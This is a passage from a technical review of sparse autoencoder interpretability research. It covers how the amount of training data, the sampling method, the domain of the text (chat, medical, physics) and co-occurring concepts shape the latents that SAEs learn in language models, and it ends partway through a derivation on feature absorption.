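The most direct study of the amount of data is *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026). They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs have nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activation. They trained the reference SAEs on 500 million activations from FineWeb, and the others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each fresh batch, for totals of 5, 25 and 50 million.

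Reconstruction improved little after the first 25 million activations. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active per token, recovered 97.9% of the loss after 5 million activations, 98.5% after both 25 million and 50 million, and 98.7% after 500 million. The unrecovered loss fell by more than a third over that range, from 2.1% to 1.3%. Most other measures showed no steady trend. Automated-interpretation scores, for example, were 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.82 at the same four amounts of data.

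The latents themselves were still changing. The table shows the percentage of latents that each smaller-budget SAE shared with the 500-million reference, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
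| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share of latents that the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B had in common with the reference rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of the data between 5 and 25 million activations, and by 12 points from 25 to 50 million. An SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while having mostly different latents. The percentages depend on the cosine threshold for counting a latent as shared. After 50 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3 8B shared 18% of its latents at a threshold of 0.7 and 49% at 0.5.

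Seed dependence limits how high these percentages can go, but it does not explain why they rise. To judge whether 28.9% is low, we would need to know what percentage of latents two SAEs with different seeds share when both are trained on 500 million activations. If it were close to the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, the SAE trained on 50 million activations would already match the reference about as well as another SAE trained on 500 million would.

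The SAEs in the table may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs of latents, and in two of the pairs, both latents have the same index in their respective SAEs (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the SAEs, with at least 16,384 latents each, had started from independent weights. Shared starting weights would make matches more likely, so SAEs trained from different seeds might share fewer latents than the table shows.

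It could also help to explain why latents often had a recognisable counterpart long before they resembled it closely. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% passed the full criterion. Such a pairing can mean little. In a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million activations from the same model, latent 2,782 responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart in the reference SAE, also numbered 2,782, responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

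Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the same amount of data. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, with 64 latents active per token, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other seeds and unstable if it had a match in neither. Among the stable and unstable latents that fired often enough to measure, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. More data helped much less when 256 latents were active per token. Even after a billion tokens, only 3.4% of all latents were stable. Many of the others were dead, but only about 16% of the alive latents were stable.

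The gains shrink as the amount of data grows. In SAEs trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. The SAEs in these seed comparisons were trained on data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, so agreement might be lower if the order varied too.

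### More data or longer training

Training on more tokens usually also means training for more steps, and either could make latents recur. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because at 2,048 activations per step, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while 500 million takes about 244,000. The results may therefore partly reflect the length of training.

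A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason so few latents matched after 5 million activations. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 80 of them active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.5% of tokens, or 24,000 times in 5 million. Most latents probably fire less often than this, but many would still have had thousands of examples.

Lim and colleagues accidentally trained their Pythia 160M SAEs on every token twice when the runs stopped after 500 million tokens and restarted from the beginning of the same text. About 67% of the latents were stable, compared with 64% for SAEs trained on Pythia 70M with a billion distinct tokens. The comparison is weak because the models differ, but it suggests that extra training steps on old text can partly substitute for new text.

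The amount of text matters more directly for rare concepts. A concept that appears once per 10 million tokens has about a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 5 million tokens, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 50 million. An SAE cannot learn a concept that never appears in its data, even with more training steps.

### Why more data cannot guarantee the same latents

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when SAEs trained on different amounts of data must end up with the same latents. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss of an SAE with weights $\theta$ over all the activations the model could produce, and let $R^\star$ be its lowest possible value. Training uses only a sample of activations. Let $a$ be the largest difference, for any weights, between the loss on the sample and the true average loss. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which the trained SAE, with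 weights $\hat\theta$, misses the lowest loss on its sample. Then

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^\star + 2a + \eta.$$

The difference $a$ counts twice because the sample can make the trained SAE look better than it is and the best SAE look worse.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Both SAEs have the same design, settings and loss, and their data follow the same distribution.
- The loss on the sample approaches the true average loss as the data grow, so $a$ shrinks to zero.
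- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss on the sample, so $\eta$ also shrinks to zero.
- All SAEs with the lowest true loss have the same latents, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different latents has a loss higher by some minimum margin.

Once $2a + \eta$ is smaller than that margin, the trained SAE's latents cannot differ clearly from those of the best SAE. The same is true of the other SAE, so the two must have similar latents. If the total number of activations keeps growing, an SAE trained on a random 1% of them would eventually agree with one trained on all of them.

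More data directly improves only $a$, and seed dependence shows that the other conditions do not hold well enough in practice. The two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M had the same design and the same sample, yet they shared fewer than half of their latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local minima of the loss, where training can stop, so $\eta$ need not shrink to zero. The last assumption can fail when, for example, twenty features lie in one plane. If several sets of latents reconstruct the plane equally well, they all have the same loss, regardless of the amount of data.

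### Random and farthest-point sampling

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the choice of activations used to train an SAE matters when their number is fixed. They compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. If the activations were the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 10, farthest-point sampling starting from 0 would choose 10 next and then 5. A random sample of three would on average include two of the four numbers near zero.

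Farthest-point sampling favoured activations with large norms, or long vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, the average norm of the selected activations was 29% above that of the full stream when the method selected 5 million activations, and 19% above it at 50 million. Random samples matched the stream's average norm. Farthest-point sampling favours long vectors because the squared distance between two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so a longer vector is farther from all the vectors perpendicular to it.

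SAEs trained on these selections reconstructed ordinary activations less well. With 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents recovered 95.1% of the loss, compared with 97.9% after random sampling. With 50 million, the gap narrowed to 97.9% versus 98.5%. A gap is unsurprising because the SAE was trained on one mix of activations and tested on another. The theorem's first assumption also fails here, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two SAEs would converge, even with unlimited data.

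SAEs trained with farthest-point sampling had higher automated interpretation scores than those trained with random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons. At 50 million activations, for example, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.853 with farthest-point sampling and 0.835 with random sampling. However, the farthest-point SAE also used fewer latents per token, about 58 instead of 80, and sparser SAEs tended to score higher with either sampling method.

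The published results allow a rough correction for this. At 50 million activations, the randomly sampled BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.835 with 80 active latents and 0.778 with 160. Linear interpolation between these points gives about 0.81 for 116 active latents. One SAE trained with farthest-point sampling had 116 active latents and scored 0.811, so sparsity alone could account for its better score. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B scored above the corresponding line at 50 million activations, so the method may have some benefit of its own there.

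Farthest-point sampling could also change which concepts get a latent. In the toy table of four concepts, tellurium had the strongest activation, but its latent would save only 16 per million tokens. If the method kept 1% of all activations but half of those for tellurium, tellurium would become fifty times as common in the training data, and its latent would save 800. That is twice the 400 for iron, assuming iron's frequency stayed the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two sampling methods mainly on overall scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether rare concepts gain latents in this way or whether those latents recur.

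### Geometric diversity and variety of topics

Activations from text about a single subject can be widely spread in activation space. In a chemistry paper, for example, "tellurium", a comma, an opening bracket and a LaTeX symbol may all produce very different activations. Text on different subjects can also produce similar activations. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate an activation in GPT-2 small, so a phrase such as "at the end of" should produce similar activations in a recipe and a football report. Farthest-point sampling would tend to keep the comma and the bracket from the chemistry paper but drop one of the two copies of the phrase, regardless of how this affected the range of topics.

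A large activation norm can reflect a token's position in a passage, so it does not show that the topic is unusual. Lim and colleagues report that in GPT-2 the activation at the first position has a norm about 34 times the median. Ghosh and colleagues removed start-of-text tokens and the most extreme activations before training, but farthest-point sampling still chose among the rest by distance, with no information about their subjects.

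Both sampling methods also drew on the same stream of web text, so comparing them does not show what happens when the text covers more subjects or comes from a different domain. Researchers could isolate the effect of topic variety by varying how many labelled subjects the text covers while keeping the number of activations and training steps fixed. They would also need several seeds for each condition, because even two SAEs trained on the same text can disagree on more than half of their latents.

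## What changes when the training text is chat, specialist or deliberately oversampled

For SAEs trained on the same model, switching the training text between web pages, chat logs and medical exam questions can change the latents more than changing the random seed does.

### Latents matched across datasets

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of training text and random seed on SAEs for GPT-2 small. The SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, the Pile, RedPajama or TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The study matches latents by the looser rule, which compares only decoder directions. The table gives the share of matched latents for TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents.

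| What differed | Matched latents |
|---|---|
| Seed (both on TinyStories) | 55.7% |
| Seed (both on OpenWebText) | 54.9% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| Text: the Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| Text: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

Changing the training text reduced the matches far more than changing the seed did, even though the SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama shared a seed, which should have made matches more likely. The lowest figures all involve TinyStories, which leaves out most of what people write about on the web.

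Other settings can matter nearly as much as the text. On TinyStories, raising the number of active latents per token from 16 to 64 left only 33% of latents matched, close to the figure for the Pile and RedPajama. The percentages also come from one small model. They don't show whether an unmatched latent's concept is missing from the other text, or whether both SAEs cover the concept but divide it differently.

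### A known target in a chat model

Matching shows that two sets of latents differ, but not which set better captures a given concept. Testing that requires a direction researchers already know is important to the model. The clearest controlled comparison of this kind, from 2024, used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Researchers trained one SAE on the model's activations on the Pile and another on its activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, a ReLU encoder and the same settings, and each trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers put each Pile passage into the model's chat format as a user message, so both datasets contained the markers that separate speakers' turns.

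Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

| SAE's training text | Rise in loss on chat logs | Rise in loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| The Pile | 0.50 | 0.28 |

On the Pile, the chat-log SAE increased the model's loss by more than twice as much as the other SAE did. The gap looks small when measured by loss recovered (93.7% compared with 97.1%), a metric that tends to make SAEs look better than they are.

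These averages do not show how well either SAE captures a particular concept. For that, the team used the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They took 64 pairs of requests, recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer, and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

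Earlier work had found that the model's refusals depend on this direction, which is evidence, independent of either SAE, that the model uses it. If an SAE has found the relevant concept, a few of its latents should be enough to rebuild $r$.

Passing all the activations through the SAE gives a reconstructed version of the direction. The decoder's bias appears in both averages and cancels out, which leaves

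$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\bar{z}_i$ its average strength. The contribution of each latent therefore depends on how much more strongly it fires on one kind of request than on the other. The team took the $k$ latents with the largest differences, refitted their coefficients to bring the weighted sum as close to $r$ as possible, and measured the squared error that remained. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to outperform a single latent from the chat-log SAE.

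One latent can remove as much squared error as 32 others if its direction is much closer to the target. As an invented example, suppose one SAE has a latent whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.8. That latent can remove 0.8², or 64%, of the squared error. If another SAE has only latents with a cosine similarity of about 0.14, each removes about 2%, and it takes 32 mutually perpendicular latents to remove 64%. The first SAE has a latent for the concept, while the second must combine many latents to represent it.

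The team's explanation, which follows the frequency rule, is that harmful text is fairly common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE with 32,768 latents gains little by keeping one for them. The web-text SAE did have a latent for references to harm, which often fired on the harmful words themselves. In the chat-log SAE, the two latents with the largest positive differences fired on the turn markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The corresponding latents in the web-text SAE fired on turn markers after the model's own answers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The team based these descriptions on a quick look at the strongest examples.

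The figure of 32 depends partly on the team's decision to rank latents by difference in strength. A search for the best combination might have needed fewer. The format could matter too. The target comes from the end of a user's turn. Every wrapped passage from the Pile has the same markers there, but the text before them is rarely a request, so the web-text SAE may lack latents for requests in general, as well as for harmful ones.

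### The chat model or the chat data

An SAE for a chat model could find chat concepts because the model learned them in chat training, or because the SAE's own training text contains them. To separate these influences, the team trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B without chat training. They used the same tokens, formatting and settings as before, so each dataset was paired with each model. The target was always the direction from the chat model.

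The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat logs reconstructed the target better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text. It also had one latent closer to the target than any in the other SAE. For this concept, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than whether the activations came from the model under study. The result also suggests that the base model already represents something close to the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, since its activations on chat logs were enough for an SAE to find it.

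The evidence covers one concept in one small model. The team trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so they could not measure how much the result varies between seeds. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because both chat-log SAEs did better than the web-text SAE trained on the chat model. But a count such as 32 could easily change with a different seed.

A much wider SAE might also have found the concept in web text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 136 billion tokens from its pretraining distribution. The paper then applies this SAE to conversations with chat-trained versions of the model and studies latents for personas. The SAE had 64 times as many latents as the ones for Qwen and was trained on 340 times as many tokens. Training on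 chat logs may therefore be a way to find chat concepts with fewer latents and less data, but not the only way to find them.

### Finding text for a specialist subject

Chat logs are easy to collect, but a researcher interested in a narrow subject may have only a handful of examples. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a way to build a specialised SAE from these few examples, called the seed set. The method uses them to retrieve related passages from a large general collection, then continues training an existing SAE on those passages. This reduces the training needed, because the existing SAE already has latents for common words and grammar.

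For physics, the team started with a seed set of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They compared several retrieval methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed set, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a separate language model to turn each passage into a vector, then picks those whose vectors are most similar to the seed set's. The team used TracIn to re-rank the results of these two methods. It takes the inner product of the loss gradients for a passage and the seed set to estimate how much a training step on that passage would lower the SAE's loss on the seed set.

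If the seed set were papers on tellurium, BM25 would favour passages containing the word "tellurium", while dense retrieval could also find a passage on cadmium compounds in solar panels that never mentions the element. This may be why SAEs trained on BM25's selection did noticeably worse on physics instructions, which the seed set did not include. SAEs trained on dense retrieval's selection did better on both papers and instructions, and re-ranking with TracIn improved results a little more. For the same number of active latents, all of these SAEs let the model predict physics text better than an SAE trained further on OpenWebText as a whole. Training repeatedly on the seed set itself improved results on physics papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests that the SAE was learning the format of the papers.

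The team also checked whether rare terms gained latents. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability its direction raises most, and counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. A token's appearance on a list is weaker evidence than a latent firing on the concept, because a latent can promote a word without responding to it.

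Retrieval can only find text that is already in the collection, and gaps in the seed set carry over to the results. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) avoids external collections by training the sparse autoencoder on text that the model itself generates.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Even within a specialist collection, some concepts are much rarer than others, and training on the average loss favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss. For a batch of $N$ items with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

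$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right).$$

When the tilt $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is almost the same as the average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose four items have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The last loss is high because the item mentions tellurium and the SAE reconstructs it badly. With ordinary averaging, the loss is 2 and each item has a quarter of the influence on the next update. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and the tellurium item has about 95% of the influence.

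Muhamed and colleagues first tested an extreme tilt on an SAE with 64 latents, trained on a tiny model that writes children's stories. The largest errors and the errors on rare tokens shrank, but the average error rose slightly. When they applied a tilt while training the physics SAE, its latents covered even more of the rare tokens. Automated descriptions of its latents also predicted their activity better than those for the untilted physics SAE did. Without the tilt, the physics SAE did no better on this test than the SAE trained on general text. The researchers attribute the improvement to broader latents, which are easier to describe. But broader latents give less precise control over a single concept, so the tilt is better suited to finding rare concepts than to fine-grained editing.

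A tilted loss gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. That includes rare concepts, but it could also include corrupted text and unusual formatting. A high tilt can also make training slow or numerically unstable.

In the most practical test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The team removed latents linked to gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table shows its accuracy for the group it handled worst.

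| SAE whose latents the team removed | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | – |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Five biographies were enough to retrieve the 8 million tokens used to specialise the SAEs. At full width, the specialised SAEs had a large advantage at first, but retraining the classifier reduced it to half a percentage point. In the narrow SAEs, the advantage remained above 30 points after retraining. This fits the frequency rule, since choosing the text carefully should help most when latents are scarce.

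The experiment used the balanced set's labels to choose which latents to remove, and a researcher facing this problem would normally lack those labels. The task may also be easier than it looks. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who helped devise the procedure, notes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

### Adding extra text on one topic

Researchers can also oversample a topic, which means keeping the general text and raising that topic's share. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that adding synthetic text on a hazardous biology topic gave an SAE more latents related to it. They later reported that classifiers for the topic worked better when they used an SAE trained this way. The frequency rule predicts the increase in latents, but some of the extra latents could reflect the style of generated text rather than the topic, because the added text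 was synthetic.

Oversampling does not always help. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted SAEs to chat data to detect prompts with harmful intent. They tried adding the prompts they used to train their detectors to the SAE's training mix, repeated various numbers of times. This had no statistically significant effect on detection, though the team warns that differences of this size are hard to distinguish from the noise between training runs. The result is compatible with Anthropic's, because the chat data may already have contained enough harmful requests for the SAE to learn whatever latents it could. Once a concept is well above the frequency threshold, adding more examples should do little to improve its chances of getting a latent.

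### SAEs trained only on medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should train SAEs for single domains instead of making general ones ever wider. They combined about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs ranged from about 16,000 latents to a million.

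At the same sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's published SAEs for the same models, and they recovered more of the prediction loss. The examples from the medical SAEs include latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the examples from Google's SAEs on the same kind of text include latents for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

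O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the error contains linear structure that more latents might have captured. The errors of the medical SAEs were less predictable than those of Google's SAEs, which suggests that the medical SAEs had captured more of the linear structure in medical text. The team concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for such a domain.

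That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Google's SAEs differ from the medical ones in the amount of training text and other training details, so this comparison, unlike the Qwen experiment, does not isolate the effect of the subject. About 94% of the medical examples come from one collection of multiple-choice entrance exam questions, and the team put all the sources into a uniform format. Uniform text is easier to reconstruct, which could account for part of the gain. Training an SAE on an equal amount of equally uniform text about law, then testing it on medicine, would show how much of the gain comes from uniformity.

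Better reconstruction also may not make an SAE more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a comparison of SAEs with simpler classifiers, says that newer SAE designs improve reconstruction but don't reliably do better on practical tasks. The automated scores don't measure usefulness either. They measure how well a latent's description predicts its activity, so a latent for "often" can score as high as one for mononucleosis, even though it is less useful to a doctor. The listed medical latents score between 0.91 and 1.00, and the listed latents from Google's SAEs score between 0.91 and 0.99.

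The amount of text also matters. In the web-text experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, latents were still changing at 50 million activations, so a researcher should check that a clinical latent recurs in other training runs before relying on it.

### Concepts lost elsewhere

When an SAE is trained on a narrow subject, the training objective does not reward keeping latents for anything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting loss in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages, then adapted it to United Nations debates using a billion tokens. The table shows the explained variance on both kinds of text.

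| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Further training of the whole SAE | 51.5% | 85.0% |
| 1,024 new latents in the same SAE, others fixed | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| A second SAE with 1,024 latents | 71.9% | 77.4% |

Training the whole SAE further gave the best result on the debates, but on general text it raised the share of unexplained variance from 28% to 49% and the number of latents active on each token from 50 to 81. Some latents had apparently changed to fire on general text where they contributed little.

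Many latents fire on both UN debates and other text, and training on the debates adjusts these latents to suit the debates. It also changes the decoder's bias, which affects every reconstruction. A latent for football that never fires during a debate would receive no ordinary updates, but methods for reviving dead latents could reassign it if it stays inactive for long enough.

The second SAE in the table avoids the problem by leaving the first one unchanged. It receives the same activation $x$ but learns to predict the first SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, on specialist text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE's decoder has no bias, so it adds nothing on tokens where none of its latents fire, which was the case for nearly all tokens in general text.

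The same method captured much that the original SAE had missed, raising explained variance from 57% to 72% on chemistry texts and from 46% to 73% on Russian texts. On the debates, however, the second SAE achieved only about half the improvement that came from training the whole SAE further, and it was hardly better than adding the same number of new latents to the first. Protecting the existing latents, as both of these methods do, probably matters most. Koriagin and colleagues also tried mixing general text into the further training, which gave a worse compromise than the second SAE.

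Researchers cannot tell from explained variance which concepts an SAE has lost. A fall of 20 points could mean that many latents have become slightly less accurate or that some concepts no longer have a latent. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test a list of general concepts before and after the change, as Templeton and colleagues did for elements and cities.

### Spare width spent on fine distinctions

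Narrow text contains fewer concepts, so a wide SAE has latents left over. These can represent subtler concepts from the subject, which is the aim, but also small variations in wording. The widest medical SAEs have about a million latents and were trained on 49 million tokens. If every latent were alive and the frequency rule held for such narrow text, the threshold would be about one occurrence per million tokens, or fewer than 50 in the whole collection. Many stock phrases from exam questions would easily pass it.

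One of the published medical latents fires on "prolapse", both of a heart valve and of the uterus, and its automated description is "Lapse Feature". It may represent the medical idea of something slipping out of place, or just a piece of a word that is common in medical text, and we can't tell which from its score of 0.97.

Extra latents can also divide a concept that one latent would have covered, which is called feature splitting. So the number of latents in a specialised SAE is a poor guide to how many distinctions the model itself makes within the subject.

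### Chat-adapted SAEs and linear probes

If SAEs lacked only the right training text, an SAE adapted to chat data should match other methods on chat tasks. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Their original SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained on the chat model's activations, but those activations came from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like the web-text SAE for Qwen. The team suspected that this hurt the SAEs' performance, so they trained new ones from scratch on real chat data, including the model's answers, and trained the existing ones further on such data. Both approaches improved detection about equally. The team recommends further training as the default because it is easier.

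They also tried resetting a share of the latents to random values before the further training, in case all the latents already represented other concepts. This made no clear difference to detection, but it could lower automated interpretation scores, possibly because the new latents had much less time to train than the ones they replaced.

The benchmark was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. Unlike an SAE, it learns from labelled examples of the concept it should detect. The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on about 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the prompts from other sources hid a harmful request, or made a harmless one look harmful, in ways absent from the training set. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt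 above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the same kind of prompts and above 0.999 on those from other sources.

Single latents from the original SAEs did much worse. Adapting the SAEs to chat data closed only about half the gap. Classifiers that combined several latents, up to about 20, came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but fell clearly behind on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected them to beat the probe on unfamiliar prompts, reasoning that a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training set.

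Part of the problem is that the SAEs lose information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the adapted ones. Adapting the SAEs with chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss. On familiar prompts the drop was below 0.003 in every case, so a researcher who tested only on those would hardly have noticed the problem.

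Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and think a mixture of them is likely. Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, or a simple combination of a few, in which case no choice of text would give it a clean latent. The SAEs may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or learned them imprecisely. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so using few latents gives no protection against them. These findings, together with other negative results, led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

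The Qwen experiment is compatible with the first explanation, even though one latent there came much closer to the target than any web-text latent did. The experiment measured how well latents rebuild the average difference between two sets of requests, which is easier than classifying individual prompts, some of them written to mislead. A latent can point in roughly the right direction and still misclassify many prompts.

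Marks argues that the test is weak evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better to unfamiliar prompts, he says, because a rule that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one that uses many. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, as in the experiment with biographies. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The loss of information in the reconstructions partly supports this reply, because it does not depend on any preference for few latents.

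The comparison may overstate the linear probe's performance, because the SAE helped the team clean the probe's training data. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and similar differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to detect question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods can also uncover such patterns. Across many datasets, its SAE-based classifiers rarely beat ordinary ones, and did best when a single latent closely matched the concept. Anthropic's classifiers for the hazardous biology topic slightly outperformed linear probes because they used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. DeepMind's team gained little from this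 method, possibly because the evidence of harmful intent in their model is concentrated at the marker that ends the user's turn.

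## How nested and co-occurring concepts are divided among latents

The latents an SAE learns depend on which concepts appear together in its training text, as well as how often each appears. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect of co-occurrence in *A is for Absorption*, using artificial data containing four features with perpendicular directions. The first feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The team then changed the data so that the second feature appeared only together with the first, still in 5% of samples. The first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent pointed along the sum of both directions.

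### Splitting, absorption and hedging

All credit card fraud is fraud, and all fraud is crime. An SAE can divide such nested concepts among its latents in several ways that mislead researchers.

With feature splitting, a narrow SAE might have one latent for fraud, while a wider SAE has separate latents for credit card fraud, tax fraud and insurance fraud. Every mention of fraud still makes one of these latents fire.

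In feature absorption, the SAE keeps a latent for a general concept, but that latent fails to fire on some instances of the concept. For example, a fraud latent might fire on most kinds of fraud but not on credit card fraud, because the latent for credit card fraud also includes the fraud direction. A researcher who read only passages where the fraud latent fires would not notice the missing cases.

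Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has a latent for one concept but none for another that tends to appear with it. For example, if an SAE has a latent for crime but none for fraud, the direction of the crime latent will include part of the fraud direction.

| | Latents in the SAE | Fault | In wider SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Credit card fraud, tax fraud, insurance fraud | No single latent covers fraud | More common |
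| Absorption | Fraud, credit card fraud | The fraud latent misses credit card fraud | More common |
| Hedging | Crime | The crime latent includes part of fraud | Less common |

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose that crime and fraud have perpendicular directions $c$ and $f$, each of length 1, and that both have strength 1 when present. Out of every 100 tokens, five are about crime without fraud and one is about fraud. The model's activation is $c$ on each of the five crime-only tokens and $c + f$ on the fraud token.

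An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs both latents to be active on the fraud token. Alternatively, the fraud latent can point along $c + f$ and reconstruct the token by itself. The crime latent must then stay inactive on the fraud token, which it does if its encoder weights are $c - f$. The weighted sum is then 1 on a token about crime but not fraud, and 1 − 1 = 0 on the fraud token.

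| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on the fraud token | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Total latent strength per 100 tokens | 7 | 6.41 |

The fraud latent fires at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ in the second case because $c + f$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, while a latent's direction has a fixed length of 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower total loss. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents on each fraud token to represent another concept. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

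They prove the general case with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. If crime appears alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with fraud with probability $p_{11}$, the average total strength is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

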